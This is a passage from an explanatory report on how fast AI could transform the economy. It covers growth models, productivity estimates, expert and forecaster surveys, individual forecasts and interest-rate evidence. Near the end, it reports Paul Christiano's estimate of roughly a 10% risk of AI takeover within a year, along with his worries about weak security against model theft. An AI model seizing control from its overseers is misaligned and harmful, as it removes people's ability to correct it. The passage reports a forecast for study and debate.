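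1. AI makes 19 of the tasks so cheap that the economy does 1,000 times as much of each. The last task, say nursing, doesn't change.
2. Since $1{,}000^{-2.33}$ is one ten-millionth, the 19 cheap tasks almost disappear from the sum, which leaves 1/20, or 0.05.
3. Output is $0.05^{-0.43}$, or 3.6 times what it was.
4. Nursing's share of all spending rises from 5% to almost 100%.

Economists call the last effect Baumol's cost disease. The tasks that machines improve most become a tiny part of the economy, so improving them further adds little to growth.

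The example assumes that nobody changes jobs. If everyone who worked on the other 19 tasks became a nurse, there would be 20 times as many nurses and output would rise 72-fold.

| Tasks that become nearly free | Elasticity | Output if workers stay put | Output if they all move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| Half | 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 95% | 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
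| 95% | 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |

The result therefore depends heavily on whether displaced accountants can become nurses. The annual growth rate also depends on how long the rise takes. Over 30 years, a 3.6-fold rise is only 4.4% growth a year, while a 72-fold rise is 15%.

In this model, automation could also continue for generations without accelerating growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023) show in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows at a constant rate. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year gives about 2% growth. Growth of 30% would require automating about 12% of them a year, and investment in machines would have to keep up.

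### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could get much better at AI research without taking over other tasks any faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop in AI research depends only on narrow capabilities.

Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes efficiency grow 23% faster, but has only 75% as much effect on broad capabilities as the previous doubling. After each doubling, broad capabilities then grow at 1.23 × 0.75, or about 92%, of their previous rate. So AI research accelerates while AI's usefulness to the rest of the economy improves ever more slowly.

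This could happen if training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and much of mathematics, and companies lack good data for other work. Cunningham and colleagues say that dividing tasks this cleanly is a strong simplification, because progress in checkable tasks might eventually spread to others.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about how fluids flow, as an example of AI speeding up research. But fields like mathematics and coding are a small part of the economy. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity in all software tasks would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and by less if it is 0.3.

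They also consider AI that does every job that can be done remotely on a computer, work they count as a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, GDP would rise by less than 20%, again assuming that nobody changes jobs. If all the office workers moved into physical work and doubled the labour available for it, the same formula would give a rise of roughly 50%. At an elasticity of 0.75, GDP would more than triple even if nobody moved.

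### Why full automation could make growth explosive

Today, an economy that keeps adding machines runs short of people to work with them. If machines could do everything, including building more machines, they would also supply the extra labour, so a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth.

Land and other natural resources would still be scarce. Trammell and Korinek allow for this with a simple formula for long-run growth:

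$$g_Y = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha}$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of technology and $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to inputs the economy can keep making more of. Today these inputs are machines and buildings, and $\alpha$ is about a third, so output grows 1.5% a year if technology improves 1% a year. Full automation adds everything that workers do to these inputs. If natural resources keep a 5% share of income, $\alpha$ rises to 95%, and the same 1% improvement in technology produces 20% growth.

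This result requires both robots that can replace people in physical work and enough natural resources to avoid a bottleneck, but not superintelligence or even faster research. If other inputs can't easily replace land or minerals, the share of income going to land and minerals will rise until growth is slow again. Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely in the foreseeable future, since people use less than a five-thousandth as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight.

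Automating research but not production has a less certain effect. Trammell and Korinek use Bloom and his coauthors' finding that economy-wide returns to research are about a third. With that figure and population growth of 1% a year, automating research raises the long-run growth of technology only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

The temporary boost could be much larger. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. The virtual researchers might develop the robots needed for full automation, which could turn the temporary boost into permanently faster growth.

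### A singularity within six years

Growth might keep accelerating even without full automation of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops that strengthen each other. In the technological loop, progress in one field speeds up research in others, as when better chips allow more AI researchers to work on software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and computing power.

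They call growth explosive if its rate keeps rising, even if growth is still only a few percent a year. This happens when the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Their plain-language account, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, says that for this to happen, each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

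A simplified version, with one kind of technology for the whole economy, shows how the threshold depends on the returns to research, $r$. Suppose AI can do a fraction $f$ of the tasks that people do now, both in production and in research. Putting this into an equation from Trammell and Korinek's review gives accelerating growth if

$$f > \frac{1-\alpha}{r+1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ at a third, the threshold is:

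- 67% of tasks if $r$ is one third, as for the US economy as a whole.
- 32% if $r$ is 1.39, Chan and colleagues' average for AI research.
- 12% if $r$ is 5, as in the chip industry.

The full model has several sectors. If AI automates the same share of tasks in each, the threshold is 13%. Automating 8% of tasks in each would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much towards the threshold as automating one in goods production, because returns to chip research have been so high. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else, and output becomes infinite within six years.

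The elasticity of substitution is the most important assumption behind these figures. Davidson and colleagues set it at 1, so a task keeps its share of total cost however cheap it becomes, and the human tasks never become a bottleneck. In the example with 20 tasks, making 19 of them 1,000 times as plentiful would raise output about 700-fold at an elasticity of 1 and 3.6-fold at 0.3.

The six-year figure also depends on AI doing all software research, and on returns to research staying near their past values even when progress is far faster than any yet observed. Physical limits on building chips and power plants could lengthen the timeline. Davidson and colleagues say that an economy only slightly above the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity.

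They accept that bottlenecks matter and show that growth can still accelerate if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. But the six-year simulation doesn't include bottlenecks, so it is better evidence that partial automation could set off an acceleration than of how quickly one would happen.

### Charles Jones's weak links

Jones and Tonetti reach a much slower result with a similar feedback loop because they assume an elasticity of 0.3. They call the tasks that hold back output "weak links".

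They start from the history of automation. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, they estimate, 87% of later productivity growth in American business would not have happened. Better machines helped mainly because firms kept using them for more tasks. Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures:

- Machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.
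- Machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 points a year faster, as in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If AI can eventually do every essential task, incomes become infinite shortly before 2060.

The slow version depends on an uncertain estimate of the share of tasks firms had automated each year. Jones and Tonetti made this estimate with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". If the true automation rate was half their estimate, the estimated lead of machines over people could fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The fast version's weakness is that it starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate.

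Critics also object to using past machines to predict how quickly AI will take over tasks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow, and therefore expects at least 30% growth by 2040. Trammell and Korinek give a reason to expect machines to take over the last human tasks eventually, even if the economy keeps inventing new ones. People have a limited set of mental and physical abilities, and machines that have all of them can do any task a person can.

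In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links, the tasks that limit output until they are automated. The disagreement is mostly about timing, since growth explodes even in Jones and Tonetti's model once the last weak link is gone. Jones and Tonetti have a good case that automating most tasks isn't enough for explosive growth, but a much weaker case for any particular date.

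The risks from AI could be high even if economic growth were slow. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that an attacker has to break only one link in a chain. AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system long before it made the economy grow much faster.

### Acemoglu's small estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu produced one of the lowest estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu multiplied the share of work that AI would affect in ten years by the average saving on that work:

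1. AI could help with about 20% of the economy's tasks.
2. It would be profitable to use for about 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks.
3. It would cut labour costs on them by about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the total saving is about 14%.
4. Productivity therefore rises by 4.6% × 14%, or about 0.66%, over the decade.

That is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti note that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of the inputs and got 0.7 points a year, about ten times as much.

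Acemoglu's inputs look out of date in 2026. The figure for labour savings came from experiments with early chatbots that helped people write or answer customers, before agents could do hours of work alone. The 23% came from a study of image recognition, and the price of AI has since fallen so quickly that many more uses should be profitable. If the 20%, 23% and 27% all rose to 50%, productivity would increase by almost 7% in ten years, close to Aghion and Bunel's figure. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to add 1.4% to productivity in three years, twice Acemoglu's estimate for ten years.

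Acemoglu's method wouldn't predict explosive growth even with better inputs, because it counts only savings on existing work. Trammell and Korinek point out that his estimate, like Aghion and Bunel's, concentrates on production rather than research. The method is reasonable for a decade in which AI remains a tool for ordinary firms, but it can't be used to test whether automated research would change the growth rate.

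### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus proposed checking economic statistics for signs that machines were about to drive growth by themselves. If they were, productivity should be accelerating, capital should be growing relative to output and taking a larger share of income, and the price of machines should be falling faster. Most of the tests came out negative, and he estimated that the few trends pointing towards a singularity would take about a century to reach it.

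The figures available in 2026 are still mixed:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | Labour productivity grew about 2.5% in a year, but most of the recent pickup seems to predate generative AI |
| Capital takes a larger share of income | The share in American business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023 |
| Capital grows relative to output | Business investment is at its highest share of GDP since 1982, but private investment outside computing has fallen |
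| Machines get cheaper faster | Prices of memory chips and software have risen |

Most of the rise in capital's share of income came before companies used generative AI, so AI can't explain much of it. Chip prices are higher because of a shortage and could come back down.

These tests are good at showing whether an economic explosion has begun, but they give little advance warning. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, one version ends in a growth explosion and another in permanent stagnation, yet growth looks the same in both for 75 years. A small sector can also grow very fast without noticeably changing overall growth. If AI produced 0.3% of output and that share tripled every year, it would be only about 8% of the economy after three years, but most of it after five.

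### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the economic effects of AI will take decades even if the technology improves quickly. Companies first have to turn a new AI method into useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they had to replace layouts built around a central steam engine. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous have good reason to adopt AI slowly.

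Suppose AI could make every firm 50% more productive. If firms took 30 years to adopt it fully, it would add about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth. If they took five years, it would add more than 8. The technology is the same in both cases, so faster AI research wouldn't remove the difference.

The best reply is that AI doesn't need new factories to start working. Customers can use it over the internet, and AI agents could help fit it into a business. New firms designed around AI could also take customers from older firms that change slowly. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth shows that some customers adopt AI quickly. But Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, found in mid-2026 that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

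Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right that most of the economy will adopt AI slowly over the next few years. Their argument applies least to AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research almost immediately. Slow adoption elsewhere would reduce these companies' revenue, but they could still have far more capable AI long before its effects appeared in GDP.

### Measured effects on the American economy

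So far AI has affected American GDP mainly through companies' heavy spending on data centres. The economist Jason Furman calculated that GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first half of 2025 without data centres and information technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*).

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and found a much smaller effect. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About one percentage point of that went on imports, which don't count towards American output, so the build-out had raised GDP by about 0.3%. Adding the effect of the stock market boom, which made people richer and more willing to spend, brought the total to about 0.6%.

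The two results measure different things. The 2025 calculation subtracted technology spending from GDP growth and held everything else constant. The 2026 calculation subtracted imports and accounted for how the rest of the economy responds. For example, the extra demand pushes up interest rates, which discourages house building. The 2026 figure is a better estimate of how different the economy would be without the boom.

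The model's estimate might still be too low. Furman's *What If* warns that the model tends to show small responses and can understate real ones. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) adds that AI may play a bigger role in the economy than headline GDP figures indicate, partly because statisticians have no single category for it.

Neither of Furman's estimates includes any gain from people using AI to produce more. The extra GDP comes from demand, and much of it could disappear if the boom ended. In Furman's simulation, losing both the build-out and the stock market gains would reduce growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which would not be enough by itself to cause a recession.

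Explosive growth would have to come from productivity, where the evidence that AI has had any effect is weak. American labour productivity grew about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that another measure rose only 0.07%. That measure, from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, removes the effects of adding equipment and of working existing staff and machines harder. These estimates are noisy, and a single year can't show that AI had no effect.

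Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far, but expect it to become large and lasting. Furman sees early signs of a gain but calls them "debatable and not large". All these productivity figures predate the rapid improvement in Anthropic's models that METR measured in the autumn, and most firms had not yet made much use of AI agents.

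## Weighing forecasts by experts, forecasters and markets

Published forecasts of AI progress seem to disagree by decades. In spring 2026, the median expert in one large survey predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050. That November, Paul Christiano estimated about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. Part of this gap is real disagreement, but part comes from the wording of the questions and from how much AI improved between the two answers.

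Before using a forecast as evidence, a reader should check the exact question, the date, who answered, and how the same source's earlier forecasts turned out.

### What the surveys asked

The 2050 figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute's panel has more than 330 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry, as well as 60 superforecasters, who made very accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics.

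The survey defined AGI as a system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, assuming they do so before 2100. On that assumption, the experts gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median expert gave the assumption itself an 80% chance, so an overall chance of 50% corresponds to a conditional chance of 62.5% (50% divided by 80%), which is reached around 2057. The same method gives a 20% overall chance of AGI by 2039.

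Small changes in wording can matter even more. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, but didn't give the same chance of machines being able to do every occupation until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Quoting only one date can make the same researchers look bold or cautious.

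Reports can also misstate what a survey measured. The panel's first round described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what share of panelists would eventually choose each as the best description. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how the institute mistakenly presented the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" might think rapid progress has almost no chance, since they expect most of the panel to choose something else.

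### METR's survey on acceleration

Few surveys include a direct question about an intelligence explosion, but METR (2025) asked one in a small pilot with 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. The question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

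This test is demanding. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, passing would require growth of more than 1,700-fold a year. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but it used a different measure and a more recent baseline, so the finding doesn't mean the company is two thirds of the way to passing.

METR also asked both groups how particular evidence would change their forecasts. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would reach that level. Success on day-long research tasks would barely change either group's forecast, since many forecasters already expected it by 2027.

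The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. They estimated the chance of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. METR found from both groups' written reasons that experts generally took the acceleration to imply AGI, while superforecasters were split on that and expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the damage.

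The pilot had only eight experts, so one person changing their mind can move the median noticeably. Only four of them had research experience in machine learning or a doctorate in computer science. The pilot is most useful for showing which evidence would change people's minds. Its 20% and 8% figures predate almost all the evidence from inside AI companies.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Both experts and superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks and in mathematics.

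| Forecast | Median or average answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | It did so in July 2025 |
| 2025: AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | About 20% for both groups | AI solved one in autumn 2026 and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, another, in November |
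| Late 2025: best score on a hard coding test by the end of 2030 | Experts 33% | A model scored 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Spring 2026: longest task AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours before the survey had even ended |

The first row comes from a tournament with 169 participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on four AI tests, and experts gave 24.6%. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't sceptical of all technology. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) likewise found that, on an earlier set of questions, forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated the growth of computing power.

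The coding result is less dramatic than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the new model reached 33%, but according to a note under the report, that meant solving 5 of 15 problems. Earlier models had already solved 3 of the 15 between them.

The Millennium Prize forecast might still count as accurate because of the rule for when a problem is considered solved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, at least two years after publication. Because of that rule, Mayland gave a 40% chance for 2030 but only 2% for 2027. Clay took seven years to recognise the one earlier solution. If it takes that long again, the official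 answer for 2030 will be "no", even though *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported the proof of the Riemann hypothesis four years before the deadline.

This record is a good reason to move the surveys' dates for AI capabilities earlier. It is a weaker reason to expect an explosion, because a high benchmark score doesn't show that automated research will keep accelerating. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. But a takeoff would change that trend, and nobody can use the formula to predict when that will happen.

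The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and the size of the long-term risks they predicted, so a reader can't just adopt the long-run views of the most accurate forecasters. Combining forecasts helped more, since the group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

AI systems now provide another source of forecasts. In a summer 2026 contest, professional forecasters narrowly beat the best AI team, but Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that the difference was not statistically significant. Such contests mostly use ordinary questions that resolve within months, however. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists answering conditional questions among the abilities that still need testing, and forecasts about takeoff depend on many conditions.

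### Making Anthropic's prediction testable

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt turns the description into something a reader can check:

1. **Replace the description with abilities.** Greenblatt infers that powerful AI could do virtually all AI research, most remote scientific work at any one company, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.
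2. **Set a date for failure.** If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction was wrong.
3. **Attach a probability.** Anthropic's wording ranged from "we expect" to "could emerge", so Greenblatt assumes it meant about 50%.
4. **Work backwards to earlier milestones.** For powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, AI should make research engineers almost 3 times as productive by June 2026 and 5 times by September. It should automate research engineering by December and all AI research by February.
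5. **Publish a rival forecast.** Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance and expected AI to make engineers 1.75 times as productive by the end of 2026.
6. **Say in advance what would change it.** If engineers were 3 times as productive by June 2026 and AI usually completed tasks lasting several weeks, Greenblatt would raise the 6% to about 15%.

Step 4 matters most because it gives people evidence before the deadline. But the milestones come from Greenblatt rather than Anthropic, so missing one is only indirect evidence against the company's prediction.

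By December 2026, the outcome was between the two forecasts. AI had not automated research engineering, and agents working alone still failed at many short research tasks. But Kwa estimated that AI made Anthropic's researchers 2.5 times as productive, well above the gain Greenblatt expected. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt admits he underestimated AI on software tasks with easily checked answers. He had expected its time horizon on them to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tests, but it was about 20 times as long.

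### Four individual forecasts and their reasons

Forecasts by individuals usually come with fuller arguments than surveys do, so readers can judge the reasons as well as the number.

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave AI at least a 60% chance of being able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He argues in *Import AI 455* that most AI research is patient engineering, and that AI has improved at it very quickly. On one Anthropic test, models had to make a small training program run faster. The best speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times. Clark concedes that AI can't yet produce radically new ideas, but thinks it may be able to automate its own development without them.

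Most of Clark's evidence comes from tasks that a computer can score, where AI does best. On a harder test, in which AI has to train small models further, it scored about half as high as human researchers. Clark also has a financial interest in AI progress, though someone inside a leading company sees evidence that outsiders don't. The 60% covers only whether AI can do the research, not how fast AI would then advance.

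Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence in autumn 2026. Earlier that year he would have put it most of a decade away. In November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites AI's progress in mathematics as a major reason. In about two years, AI went from barely managing school competition problems to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, mostly by persisting and connecting known ideas. Patel thinks this approach suits AI research even better than mathematics, because companies want methods that work and don't need a deep theory of why.

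Cindy Wu objected that the hard part is defining a measure of progress that AI can't exploit. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it learns a new video game. That answers the objection for improvements to basic learning methods, but not for skills that only an expert can judge. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI will become superhuman at the engineering but doesn't expect the resulting models to be different in kind.

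Christiano's warning is the most urgent. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if companies don't slow down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%, and higher if developers take no precautions that significantly slow them. One reason is that he doubts companies could safely pause partway through an intelligence explosion. Their security is too weak to stop someone stealing a model they had decided not to release, so he wants them to pause work on better algorithms until they fix it. Christiano has long expected gradual progress, so his alarm is more informative than the same forecast from someone who always predicted a sudden jump. The 10% depends on further judgements about control and security, so it shouldn't count as a second forecast of speed.

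Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence doesn't justify high confidence that software can keep improving itself on a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), he gives an intelligence explosion a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and his median for full automation is 2040. These forecasts are consistent because he thinks an early explosion is possible but expects a long period of ordinary progress if it doesn't happen. On the same podcast, Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion above 50%, but both agree that either number is high enough to require a serious plan.

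### What interest rates imply

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so market prices might be better evidence than surveys. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that if investors expected explosive growth, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract savings. Expecting human extinction would have the same effect, because savings would be useless.

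A standard formula for the real interest rate is

$$i = d + \theta g$$

where $d$ is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, $g$ is expected growth, and $\theta$ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If $d$ is 1% and $\theta$ is 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Long-term rates in early 2023 were nowhere near that. Chow and his coauthors concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, for good or ill, within about 30 years.

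The argument is much weaker against someone who thinks an explosion is possible but unlikely. Suppose growth might jump from 2% to 30% after ten years. If it did, people would be about 230 times as rich in 30 years, and a bond's fixed payment would be worth almost nothing to them. If growth stayed at 2%, they would be only 1.8 times as rich, and the payment would still matter. A 20% chance of the jump would therefore lower the bond's value today by about a fifth, which corresponds to only a small rise in its yearly interest rate.

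| Chance that growth jumps to 30% in ten years | Real interest rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 100% | 21% |

The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was about 1.5% at the start of 2023 and about 2.5% during 2025. Rates this low are hard to reconcile with investors being nearly certain of explosive growth, but investors could easily believe there is a 20% chance of it. The one-point rise is slightly more than a 20% chance would add, but it is weak evidence that investors had come to believe in that chance, because central banks had also tightened policy and governments were borrowing heavily. Spending on data centres also pushes rates up, whether or not AI leads to explosive growth.

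A more direct test is to watch how bond yields move when AI companies release new models. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term yields typically fell around major releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple theory, a fall means investors expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. The sample is small, though, and investors may have been reacting to other news.

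There are three good objections to the interest-rate argument. First, investors may not have thought about explosive growth from AI, and those who have can't easily profit from a mistake that other investors might not notice for a decade. Second, AI could make people save more if they fear losing their jobs, or if most of the gains go to people who own AI companies, and that would push interest rates down even as growth rose sharply. Third, bond prices reflect expected consumption rather than AI's abilities, so an intelligence explosion confined to AI companies might hardly affect bond prices.

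Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits but also raises the interest rate investors use to value them, and the profits may go to new companies. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 is therefore better evidence about the finances of particular companies than about the speed of takeoff.

### Combining two conflicting forecasts

Christiano's one in three and the roughly 20% that Patel attributes to Erdil look fairly close. To combine them, a reader first has to make them answer the same question:

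1. Choose the question. Here it is whether AI better than human experts at almost everything will exist by the end of 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development.
2. Extend Christiano's forecast, which runs only to November 2027. If the chance stays at one in three per year, it reaches 58% by the end of 2028. If it then halves, because a year without superintelligence would suggest that the feedback loop is weak, it reaches 46%. Take 50%.
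3. Shorten Erdil's forecast. He said 10–20% over three years, which runs to November 2029. Spread evenly, that is 7–14% by the end of 2028. Patel's written summary says about 20% "before 2029", so 15% is a reasonable compromise.
4. Adjust for the condition. Erdil didn't exclude a deliberate slowdown. If he gives a 10% chance to one that would prevent the event, his figure rises only from 15% to 17%, which is too little to matter here.
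5. Average the two. Equal weights give about 33%. Averaging the odds instead, with a geometric mean, gives about 30%.

Christiano's forecast is 50% and Erdil's is 15%, a much larger gap than there first appeared to be. Their average also depends on how much the reader trusts each of them. Giving Erdil three times Christiano's weight lowers it to 24%, and the reverse raises it to 41%. Neither has a scored record on questions like this that would show how much weight each deserves.

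Adding more forecasts would improve the combined estimate less than it seems, because most people who revised their views in November 2026 had read the same METR report. Erdil says he disagrees with both Christiano and Kokotajlo mainly about how far software can improve itself on fixed resources. A good measurement of the returns to research should therefore change the combined estimate more than another forecast would.
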